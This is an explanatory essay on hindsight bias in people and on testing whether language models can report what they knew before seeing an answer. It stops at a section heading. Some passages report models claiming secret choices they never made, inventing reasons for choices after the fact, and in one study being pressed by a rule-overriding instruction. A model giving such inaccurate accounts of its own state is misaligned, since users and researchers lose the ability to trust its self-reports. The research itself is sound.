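# Testing whether language models can report what they knew before seeing the answer

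## Hindsight bias in people, and the question it raises for language models

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely they considered, or would have considered, that outcome beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and have studied it in experiments since the 1970s. A related problem arises with large language models, because the correct answer has often already appeared in the conversation when users and researchers ask a model what it knew, how confident it was and why it gave an answer.

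Suppose a user tells a chatbot that an alligator has 76 teeth and asks, "Would you have known this?" The chatbot replies yes. If it had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, it may simply be reporting that answer, as a person would report a memory. It may instead be inferring that the number was probably available to it, because animal trivia is common in its training text. Or it may be making up an agreeable reply that has no connection to what it would have produced unaided. The reply reads the same in all three cases, and the 76 in the question may have helped to produce it.

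Psychologists met this difficulty first in people, and tests on models borrow from the experiments they built to get round it.

### Nixon's travels and the Gurkha war

Shortly before President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once or announcing that the trip had been a success. They used similar forms for his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Nobody told the students they would be tested later. Some time after each trip, the same students received the form again, with the outcomes in a different order, and were asked to repeat their original probabilities. If they could not remember a figure, they were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. On a final form, they marked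 which events they believed had happened.

About three quarters of the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent when two weeks separated the forms and 84 percent when three to six months did. For events that they believed had not happened, only 57 percent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is barely distinguishable from chance. By the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the data, students remembered an event first rated at 40 percent as roughly 69 percent if they thought it had happened and 32 percent if they thought it had not. The students also remembered being surprised less often than their original ratings implied. They believed that a tenth of the events they had originally rated at zero had happened, but that hardly any of the events they remembered rating below 30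 percent had.

In his other early study, Baruch Fischhoff did not have to wait for events to happen, because he supplied the outcomes himself. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the 1975 paper) describes how he gave students a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought well in the mountains, while the British commanders were used to the plains and suffered several minor defeats. The passage left out the outcome, and Fischhoff listed four possibilities: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

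Fischhoff divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four also read a sentence saying that one of the four results had occurred. The sentence named a different result for each group, so three groups read a false one. All the students then estimated the probability of each result based on the passage.

It can be reasonable to raise the probability of a result after learning that it happened. In Fischhoff and Beyth's example, an urn holds an unknown mix of red and blue balls. After two red draws and two blue ones, drawing another blue ball is good reason to think blue more likely than before. So in a second experiment Fischhoff again told students a result but asked them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened", which made any influence of the result an error. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that students gave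 to each result of the Gurkha war in the two experiments. The groups that were not told a result gave different averages because one consisted of English speakers and the other of Hebrew speakers.

| Result of the war | Experiment 1: no result supplied | Experiment 1: this result supplied | Experiment 2: no result supplied | Experiment 2: this result supplied, students told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
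| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 | 29.4 | 29.8 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 | 34.7 | 31.9 |
| Stalemate, settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 | 12.4 | 21.2 |

Fischhoff also used three other events, a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. Across all four events in the first experiment, telling people a result raised the probability they gave it by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and the rise appeared in each of 24 comparisons. With the instruction to ignore the result, the average rise was still 9.2 points. The effect in the second experiment was weakest for the Gurkha war. Only the probability of a stalemate with a settlement rose clearly, while that of a British victory hardly changed and those of the other two results fell slightly. Fischhoff saw no reason for this except sampling error, which is plausible with fewer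 than 21 students in each group, but his most famous example is therefore not the best evidence for his conclusion.

Knowing the result also changed which facts students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read that the British won rated the statement that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses at 5.78. Those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.11, and those given no result rated it 4.28. Students told to ignore the result showed a similar pattern, so they misjudged their earlier reasons as well as their earlier probabilities. In a third experiment, students who knew the result tried to answer as uninformed students had, but their answers still shifted by an average of 8.7 points.

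### The memory design and the hypothetical design

Each of the two studies is an example of a procedure that researchers still use. Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, explain both procedures with a question about the number of keys on a piano. In the *memory design*, a participant guesses 50, later learns that the number is 88, and then recalls her first guess as 80. In the *hypothetical design*, the participant first learns that a piano has 88 keys and is then asked what she would have guessed without knowing. She again says 80, while people who do not know the answer guess around 50.

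The *foresight estimate* is the answer or probability that someone gives without knowing the outcome. The *reconstructed estimate* is what the person later claims they said, or would probably have said. The *hindsight shift* is the reconstructed estimate minus the foresight estimate, with movement toward the learned outcome counted as positive. In Fischhoff's second experiment, the hindsight shift for a stalemate with a settlement was 21.2 minus 12.4, or 8.8 points.

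An advantage of the memory design is that the experimenter has a record of the original answer. If a participant wrote 50 and now remembers writing 80, she is wrong, and nobody has to argue about what she would have said. But the design tests memory together with the ability to imagine not knowing the answer. A participant who remembers writing 50 shows no hindsight shift, even if she is bad at imagining her own ignorance. People also forget for ordinary reasons, so a good experiment includes control questions whose answers participants never learn. Recall errors on those questions should scatter in both directions, and only a surplus of errors toward the truth counts as bias.

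In the hypothetical design, participants who are told the answer never gave an earlier estimate, so they have to reconstruct what they would have said without knowing it. The experimenter compares their estimates with those of a group that was not told the answer. This can show that the informed group's estimates are too close to the truth as a whole, but not that any one member's estimate is wrong. If the two groups happened to differ from the start, that difference will be mistaken for hindsight bias or hide it.

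It is not settled how much the results differ between the designs. A chapter the CIA (1999) published for its analysts describes an experiment in which about 320 people answered 75 almanac questions and gave a probability for each answer. Some later had to reproduce their answers after seeing the correct ones circled. Others saw new questions with the correct answers marked and were asked to respond as if they had not been told. Both groups overestimated what they had known, but the group with new questions did so more. Fischhoff and Beyth, however, also gave their forms to 64 students who had made no predictions before Nixon's trips, and found roughly the same bias in them as in the students who had. Writing down a prediction did little to reduce the bias, at least for people who could no longer remember it.

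### Whether the memory changes or gets lost

Fischhoff proposed that people immediately absorb an outcome into everything else they know about the event, so they can't return to their earlier state of mind. The new knowledge alters their memory of the earlier judgment or makes it inaccessible. In the competing account, learning the outcome doesn't affect that memory. People simply forget their earlier judgment and reconstruct it from what they know now. For example, someone who guessed that the Eiffel Tower was 100 metres high, learns that it is 324, and has forgotten the guess may try to reconstruct it by starting at 324 and working downward, but stop too early, perhaps at 200.

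Some findings in the 2016 review by Bernstein and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a strong form of the first account. When experimenters discredit the correct answer after giving it, the bias disappears, which would be unexpected if the answer had overwritten the earlier judgment. The bias can also reverse. In an experiment by Yopchick and Kim, participants read about a battle in which one side had much better discipline, and then learned that this side had lost. They thought that people who didn't know the outcome would find it less likely than such people actually did. Rebuilding can explain this, because the losing side's discipline brings to mind reasons to expect it to win.

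A statistical method can separate the two processes. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, gave 194 people twenty questions with numerical answers between 1 and 100. Later the participants learned the correct answers to half of the questions and tried to recall their own first answers to all of them. The researchers classified each recalled answer by its position relative to the first answer and the truth, such as exactly on the first answer, between the two, or exactly on the truth. They then fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that treats each response as the end of a branching path and estimates the probability of each branch from how often each kind of response occurs.

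A simplified version of the tree has three forks. With probability *r*, the participant recalls the first answer exactly. Otherwise the participant reconstructs it, and with probability *b* the truth biases the reconstruction. A participant whose reconstruction is biased gives the truth itself as the earlier answer with probability *c*, and otherwise gives a number shifted toward the truth. The chance of a biased response is therefore (1 − *r*) × *b*, and the chance of giving the truth as the earlier answer because of this bias is (1 − *r*) × *b* × *c*. The model estimates *r* separately for questions with and without feedback. If learning the truth damages the old memory, *r* should be lower for questions with feedback.

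Recall of the earlier answer was only slightly lower for questions with feedback. The difference was about 0.05 and was not statistically significant in any of the eight age groups, but it was in the same direction in all eight, so a small effect on memory is probably real. Biased reconstruction was significant in five of the groups. Among people aged 61 to 95, the probability of recalling the earlier answer (*r*) was 0.42 for questions with feedback, and the probability of biased reconstruction when recall failed (*b*) was 0.53, so about 31 percent of their responses were biased reconstructions. The figure for adults aged 18 to 29 was 11 percent, because they remembered more and their estimated *b* was lower, at 0.31. However, that group had only sixteen people, and its estimate of *b* was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When the correct answer biased their reconstruction, children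 aged three and four gave it as their own earlier answer more than half of the time, which older children and adults seldom did.

On this evidence, most hindsight bias in people comes from how they reconstruct their earlier answers. The results also show that an average shift alone is weak evidence of its cause, because two people can be equally biased overall, one through poor memory and the other through poor reconstruction.

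A newer line of work treats the bias as a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* reports that Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found in 2023 that people misremember their earlier judgments even when they have learned only the values of *other* objects in the same domain. The bias occurred alongside better estimates for new objects. If this is right, people can misjudge what they used to think about a question without seeing its answer, provided they learn enough about other objects in the domain.

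### How well the effect replicates

Two large reviews found a modest hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, with unusually large effects for almanac questions. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) covered 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people with and without outcome knowledge. The 1991 correlation converts to about 0.35 on that scale, which is close to the 2004 result.

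Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. The online replication atlas kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff (1975), *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment, which told people to ignore the result, with 890 people. They found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, larger than the typical effect in the reviews. They also reproduced an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40.

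Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same second experiment on 431 people in Brazil, following a preregistered plan. They found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgments, and the pooled effect across all comparisons was only 0.12. The other failed replication in the atlas, by Pinto (2024), also combined Fischhoff's experiment with questions about depressive symptoms, so the two may not be fully independent.

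One failed replication does not outweigh two reviews of about a hundred studies each, especially when a successful replication had twice as many participants. But it does suggest that the hypothetical design with short historical passages produces the bias less reliably than its fame implies. The original data already showed signs of this, since three of the four possible outcomes of the Gurkha war showed no real rise in the second experiment. Finding no shift after trying a few such passages on a language model is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the bias.

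The finding that people show the bias even when they try to avoid it looks more solid. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The text it receives is its *context*. In a chatbot, the context contains the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, and any instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. The model uses the context to compute a *next-token probability* for every token in its vocabulary, which is how likely that token is to come next. Software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities,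 adds it to the context and runs the model again. Because of this random picking, called *sampling*, the same question can get a yes on one occasion and a no on another.

The computation depends on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set by training on large amounts of text. An answer can therefore influence a reply through the weights, if it was in the training text, or through the context, if it appears there. A researcher can vary the context just as Fischhoff varied his passages, by giving a model the same 150 words with or without the statement that the British won.

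Researchers with access to the next-token probabilities can also detect changes that don't alter the reply. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.30 when someone asks whether a British victory was likely. With the result in the context, the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.05. The most probable reply is "yes" both times, so someone who saw only the replies might not notice a change. But the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, rises from 0.69 to 2.89. In Fischhoff's data, supplying a result multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average, which adds 0.67 to the log-odds.

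In ordinary use, a conversation changes a model's context but not its weights. Starting a new conversation without the answer in it therefore gives a *fresh copy* of the model, with the same weights and none of the earlier text. (Some chatbots carry over notes from past conversations, so a tester has to switch that feature off.) A fresh copy doesn't remove an answer learned in training, because that answer is stored in the weights.

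When a language model has been given the answer in its context, a researcher can delete the answer and ask the same model again, which was impossible in the human experiments. Fischhoff could not find out what the students who had read of a British victory would have said without that sentence, so he asked other students and compared averages. Fischhoff and Beyth did get both estimates from the same people, but only because they had asked before Nixon left, and their students might have remembered the first form when they filled in the second. With a language model, the researcher can wait until the model has stated what it would have answered before asking again without the answer, and can repeat the question as many times as the comparison needs.

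## What a model could be reporting when it says what it knew

A model that replies "Yes, I would have known that an alligator has 76 teeth" can be right in one sense of "known" and wrong in another. The word may refer to several different facts about a model, and experiments show that some of these can be true when others are false.

The reply could mean that a fresh copy of the model, asked how many teeth an alligator has, would answer 76. That is the model's foresight estimate, and anyone can check it by asking a fresh copy. Sampling makes the answers vary, so the result is a frequency. For example, the model might answer 76 in 30 out of 100 tries.

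It could also mean that the model would have given 76 a high probability, even if it would have answered something else. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) describes a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but still gives the correct answer, Olympia, a high score. On questions drawn from the database DBpedia, the small model Llama 3 8B ranked the correct answer first only 17.2 percent of the time, but ranked it among its top five 57.9 percent of the time. Allowing five guesses is lenient, though, and most people would also score higher that way.

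The reply could also mean that the fact is somewhere in the model's weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it after a strong cue, such as the context where the fact originally appeared, and treats recalling it in answer to an ordinary question as a separate ability. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a classifier to judge from a model's internal representations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9 percent of questions, the classifier scored the true answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts.

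That finding matters for reports made in hindsight, because a user who mentions 76 has already supplied the answer, and producing it is harder for the model than recognising it. If the model recognises the number as correct, "I knew that" describes something real about its weights. "I would have said that" could still be false, because the model might not have produced 76 in any of a thousand attempts.

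Finally, "what you knew" can refer to what the model was representing at a particular moment, such as while it was writing an answer. Researchers look for this in the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes from the text to get its next-token probabilities. They usually use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of activations.

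### Wrong answers that a model could have recognised

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied cases in which a model's state while answering conflicted with the knowledge it showed when asked separately. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. In separate conversations, they asked the same model for Clinton's birthplace and profession. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, so the model had the knowledge to recognize its mistake.

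They then wrote the answer into the model's own turn and let the model continue. Text inserted this way is called a *prefill*. The model could stop there, add some detail about Clinton, or retract the answer. Models retracted between 1.5 and 26 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

One possible explanation is that the models detected the error but did not mention it. To test this, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on correct and incorrect answers to unrelated trivia questions, then applied them to the activations just after the model's answer. If the models had detected their errors, the probes should have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The probes separated them poorly, but were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. So at that point, the models mostly represented their wrong answers the same way as correct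 ones.

The signal that the probe detects also affects whether the models retract an answer. When Yang and Jia pushed the activations at the end of the answer toward "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers, and when they pushed toward "correct", retractions almost disappeared. The push did not seem to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. In a variant where Llama 3.1 8B had to continue after the word "is", it retracted 97 percent of wrong answers, but only about half of its retractions were justified. Retracting at random would have given about the same share, because about half of the answers in the test set were wrong.

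Yang and Jia call what the probe reads a "momentary belief". The term is convenient but goes a little beyond the evidence. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) warns, a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones may have picked up some other property that happens to differ between them. Even so, a model that later says "I knew Clinton wasn't born in New York" would be right about what its weights store but probably wrong about its state when it answered.

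A reply can also match one of these facts by luck or by a good guess. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Whether an earlier state could cause a later report depends on the order of the model's computations.

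### From text to state to token

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model generates each token as a sequence: the text so far, the model's internal state, the scores for possible next tokens, the chosen token, and the new text that includes it. The internal state consists of the activations the model computes from the text and its weights.

The only random step is the software's choice of each token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random that choice is. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, and higher temperatures make the choice more random. Before the choice, the same text and weights produce the same state, apart from small rounding differences between computers. A later question such as "What did you think at first?" adds new text, so the model answers it from a new state.

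However, the new state does not replace the old one. For every token, each layer computes a *key* and a *value*, two lists of numbers that later tokens can use. The layer compares a new token's *query* with all the keys so far to determine how much of each value goes into the new token's state. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) writes this as *h*ₜ = Attention(*Q*ₜ, *K*₁…ₜ, *V*₁…ₜ), where *h*ₜ is the state at token *t*. The keys and values cover only tokens 1 to *t*, so adding text leaves the activations of earlier tokens unchanged, a property that *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. Software normally stores the keys and values in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

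In principle, a model can draw on an earlier state when it answers a later question. If it leaned toward 80 teeth before the user revealed the answer, the activations from that point are still in the cache and can be read. Experiments such as those in *Latent Introspection* (2026) alter stored activations to test whether later answers use them. But *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) points out that the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. The cache can therefore preserve a leaning that follows from the text, but not a random choice that the model never wrote down.

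Many recent models also write private reasoning before they answer. This text can record an estimate or a choice, but the model can refer back to it only as long as the service keeps it. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that some services delete the reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default. The same model may therefore be able to look up its earlier reasoning in one product but have to guess at it in another.

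In the hypothetical design, the user discloses the answer before asking anything, so the model has no earlier estimate to recall and can only simulate one. When someone writes "An alligator has 76 teeth. Would you have known this?", the closest thing to an earlier estimate is the model's internal state at the words "An alligator has". The 76 could not have affected that state, which may contain some expectation of what comes next. If the user had written "76 is the number of teeth an alligator has", there would be no such state, because the number comes first.

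### The secret number

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) considers a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object. A human player would pick an object at the start and stick to it, but a chatbot with only the visible conversation to work from doesn't generate one until the reveal. If the reveal is generated again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well.

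Shkolnikov turned this into an experiment with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten two-digit numbers, indexed from 0 to 9, and continued: "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." The experimenter's software wrote "DONE" into the model's turn, so the text was identical in every run. When asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over the ten possibilities.

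If one run ends in 3 and another in 7, the two runs still had the same text, and therefore the same state, until the software picked the token that revealed the number. The model could not have secretly chosen 3 in the first run and 7 in the second before that point. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of taking a later report of a choice as proof that the choice existed earlier. Setting the temperature to zero would make every run end in the same number, but that number would still come from a state that the model computed after reading the question.

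This argument follows from how the models work and would hold for any model run this way. An experiment was needed to find out whether the models can report a secret choice when there is one, so Shkolnikov put a choice into the context before asking about it.

| What the context contained before the question | What the models answered |
|---|---|
| An instruction to choose secretly, but no choice | Answers spread across the ten options |
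| The statement "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" | Index 8 received about 99.9 percent of the answer probability |
| The same kind of statement, with a question about the number itself instead of its index | The correct number in all 160 cases |
| A choice that the model had made by sampling and that stayed in the conversation | The model favoured its own choice in about 99 percent of cases |

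The models' explanations followed the same pattern. Shkolnikov asked the models why they had chosen their option and had them begin with "I chose index N because". They justified whichever number had come out, although no reason for it could have existed earlier in that run. When the context stated a choice and a reason for it (that 8 was an even-numbered option), the models gave that reason. A model can therefore take a reason from the text or make one up afterwards, and the wording of its explanation may not show which.

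Shkolnikov's models could not write private reasoning. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could record a secret this way. Four open-weight models hosted games of Hangman, and after four turns the researchers split each game into branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2 to 12 percent of games when the researchers deleted the private reasoning between turns, and in 82 to 98 percent when they kept it. Without the reasoning, the larger GPT-OSS model often confirmed several words, while the smaller one tended to deny them all.

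Commercial chatbots make similar claims about secrets they may never have had. In late November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it had to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number, but its scores eventually contradicted one another. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its scores or said it had forgotten the number. Saying it had forgotten still implies that it once had a number in mind, though it sounds more candid than making one up.

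Consistent answers would not have proved that there was a number, either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that has no fixed number. For each guess, it picks a random number that fits all its earlier scores and scores the guess against that, so it never contradicts itself. Simulated players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat this host, the same average as against a host with a fixed number.

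### When a later answer stands in for an earlier belief

Deferred commitment is a problem for research that uses a model's later answers to measure its earlier beliefs. Shkolnikov's main example is *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues also asked models to choose secretly from ten options and then answer yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy, "What is the specific target's index you selected?" They treated the answer as the model's internal belief at that point. In the game with numbers, the answer changed on 17 to 100 percent of turns, depending on the model, and they concluded that the models' hidden goals drift.

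They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which removes chance as an explanation for the changes but does not show that the model had a goal that could drift. Each question and answer adds text to the context, so a model that has not chosen a number may favour 3 after one turn and 7 after the next. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the context contained no choice, and almost none when it did. Luo and colleagues likewise found that models stayed consistent when the context contained their target. The two studies report mostly the same behaviour but differ on what the changing answers measure.

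The wording of the question also matters. Luo and colleagues used an instruction that overrides the rules of the game to get the model to reveal its number. When Shkolnikov tried this kind of instruction, it changed the answers mainly in games without an established choice, as one would expect if the models were making up an answer when asked.

Luo and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers close to the first one it gave. After this training, its answer changed on 14 percent of turns, down from 37 percent. But stability alone is a poor sign of memory, because a model that named 7 in every game would never change its answer and would not need to remember anything.

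### Leanings that were never put into words

The best reply to Shkolnikov is that a model's activations may carry a leaning before any text expresses it, and there is good evidence that they do. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no problems and told them to reason before answering. A linear probe could usually predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing. It scored at least 0.98 when the models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism or whether some behaviour was socially acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic problems, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the answer,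 so the leaning had some effect on the answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same in much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models' final answers could be read from their activations well before the written reasoning revealed them, especially on easy recall questions.

Researchers can also track a leaning without a probe. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen model work through simple arithmetic questions and end with a verdict of yes or no. At each token, they calculated the log-odds of the two verdicts, as if the model had to give one immediately. They counted the model as committed once the log-odds favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, or about 88 percent to 12, and never afterwards favoured the other. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. The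 measure tracked what the model was going to answer, even when that answer was wrong. It also depends on the exact words used for each verdict, so Zhang and colleagues do not equate it with a belief.

A model's leaning can even differ from its final answer. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is correct, since the car has to be there. In six runs that ended with "drive", Jo used a second language model to interpret the activations just before the answer, and in five of them the interpretation was "walk". Six runs are very few, and the results depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the second model. But if the pattern is real, a later report such as "I was going to recommend driving all along" would describe the model's answer and not its earlier state.

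None of this shows that the model had picked its secret number before revealing it, because the model computes the same leaning from the same text in every run. The state after "DONE" might favour 7 over the other options, but it would favour 7 equally in the run where the model later answers 3. Shkolnikov accepts that models can represent a target internally and objects only to treating a later answer as a measurement of it.

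The evidence that models lean towards an answer before seeing it is more encouraging for questions of fact. A model that has read "How many teeth does an alligator have?" may well favour one number before it writes anything, and a later report could describe that leaning correctly or incorrectly. Checking the report requires measuring the leaning as it was before the answer was disclosed, either from the model's activations at that point or from a fresh copy given only the text up to there.

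## How to build the test: baselines, disclosure and controls

A fresh copy is the easier baseline to obtain because it requires only a new conversation, not access to activations. Anyone can use it to run a version of Fischhoff's experiment on a chatbot. The hard part is making sure that any difference between the conversations comes only from the disclosed answer.

### The hypothetical design

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) ran this design on six configurations of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small Qwen3-8B. The test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In an invented example of the same kind, a café puts up a sign offering free refills, after which the queue might get longer or the coffee might run out by noon. A slightly simplified version of the procedure follows.

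1. Describe the café in a fresh conversation and ask how likely it is that the queue got longer. In another, ask how likely it is that the coffee ran out. The replies are the foresight estimates.
2. In a new conversation, describe the café, state that the queue got longer, and ask the model to set this aside and give the probability it would have given from the situation alone. Do the same for the coffee in another conversation. The replies are the reconstructed estimates.
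3. Repeat step 2 without the request to set the outcome aside.
4. Disclose each outcome again, but ask the question from step 1.

Each question gets its own conversation, so no estimate can influence another. The order is random, and the model has no web search or other tools to look things up. Jhang also asked every question in two answer formats, which made 16 calls per situation and 1,440 per configuration.

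Steps 1 and 2 are enough to calculate a hindsight shift. If F is the foresight estimate and R the reconstructed estimate after the same outcome has been disclosed, the mean shift for outcomes O₁ and O₂ is

shift = ½ × {[R(O₁) − F(O₁)] + [R(O₂) − F(O₂)]}

With invented numbers, in percent:

| Outcome | Foresight estimate | Reconstructed estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue got longer | 60 | 68 | +8 |
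| The coffee ran out | 30 | 41 | +11 |
| Mean shift | | | +9.5 |

Disclosing each outcome in turn cancels any bias towards one outcome that is the same whichever outcome is disclosed. Suppose the model favours the longer queue whenever it is asked a retrospective question. It might then add 10 points to its estimate for the queue when the queue is disclosed, and take 10 from its estimate for the coffee when the coffee is disclosed. Averaged together, the two shifts cancel.

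Averaging does not remove a habit of giving higher numbers to all retrospective questions. To detect this habit, a tester can disclose the longer queue and ask what estimate the model would have given for the coffee. The habit would raise this estimate too, while hindsight bias should lower it if the outcomes are mutually exclusive. Fischhoff's four outcomes of the Gurkha war were mutually exclusive, but some of Jhang's pairs were not.

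### The memory design

Pohl, Bayen and colleagues (2018) give a full procedure for testing people in *Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias*. They asked 278 participants aged 8 to 82 to answer 48 questions, such as how many months elephants are pregnant, and then collected the forms. After 25 minutes of unrelated tests, the participants tried to recall their answers. They were not told the correct answer for a third of the questions. For another third, the experimenter read it aloud, and for the rest it also appeared on the form and on a screen. Among answers that participants did not recall exactly, the average shift toward the correct answer was 0.01 standard deviations with no disclosure, 0.19 when they only heard the correct answer and 0.28 when they could also see it.

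A tester can follow the same steps with a model: ask the question, let it answer, disclose the truth and ask what its first answer was. But the first answer normally stays in the context, so the model only has to copy it, like a participant who gets to keep the first form. A correct reply shows that the model can look something up in a conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model can estimate what it knew.

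The tester can instead delete the first answer from the conversation. This removes the activations that came from it too, so the model can only estimate what it would have said, as in the hypothetical design. The model may also reply, correctly, that it has no record of an earlier answer, and the tester should count such replies separately.

For numerical answers, the usual index is

recall index = (recalled − original) / (truth − original)

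Suppose a model first answers 30, is shown the correct answer, 50, and then recalls its first answer as 36. The recalled answer has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the correct one, so the index is 6/20, or 0.3. An index of 0 means accurate recall, and 1 means the model reported the correct answer as its earlier one. A negative index means the recalled answer moved away from the correct one.

The index is undefined when the original answer was correct, because the denominator is zero. Pohl and colleagues excluded these cases, which made up only 3.5 percent of answers because the questions were hard. A model might answer most of the same questions correctly, leaving few to analyse.

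The index can also become extreme when the original answer is close to the truth. If the original answer is 49, the truth 50 and the recalled answer 44, the index is −5, which would outweigh many ordinary results. In their study of people aged 3 to 95, Bernstein and colleagues therefore used another measure. They calculated how much closer to the truth the recalled answer was than the original, and divided this by the standard deviation of the answers to that question. If the standard deviation is 10, this example scores −0.5 and the earlier one 0.6. They then took each participant's median, which limits the influence of extreme values.

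Pohl and colleagues also analysed exact recalls separately, because a combined average can hide differences in how people err. For example, a model that repeats 90 of 100 answers exactly and has an index of 0.5 on the other ten averages 0.05. A model that repeats 50 exactly and has an index of 0.1 on the rest has the same average, although the first is far more biased when it fails to recall.

Control questions, for which the model never learns the truth, matter even more for models than for people. Suppose a model's answers to a question average 40, but its first answer was 30. The tester deletes that answer and asks the model to recall it. The model will probably say something near 40. If the truth is 50, the index will be about 0.5 even without hindsight bias. The same thing happens on the control questions, so the tester can subtract their average index.

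### Errors that cancel

A model can have a mean shift of zero and still be wrong about every estimate. Suppose another model gives the same foresight estimates for the café, 60 and 30, but reconstructs them as 75 and 15. The differences are +15 and −15, so its mean shift is 0. Its *mean absolute error*, which ignores the direction of each difference, is 15 points. The model with the clear hindsight bias has a mean absolute error of 9.5.

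Both figures are needed because the signed shift measures a systematic pull toward the outcome, while the absolute error measures how far off a typical report is. The two moved in opposite directions in an experiment in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). Telling two models to disregard a person's race and gender mostly reduced the average differences between groups, but moved individual answers further from those the models gave without that information. Christian and Mazor point out that a bias in favour of one user does not make up for a bias against another.

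Absolute error is never zero, because even two batches of foresight estimates from the same model differ. If they differ by 4 points on average, an absolute error of 5 points in the reconstructed estimates is hardly worth reporting. The tester should therefore collect two foresight batches and compare them with each other.

### The model may already know the answer

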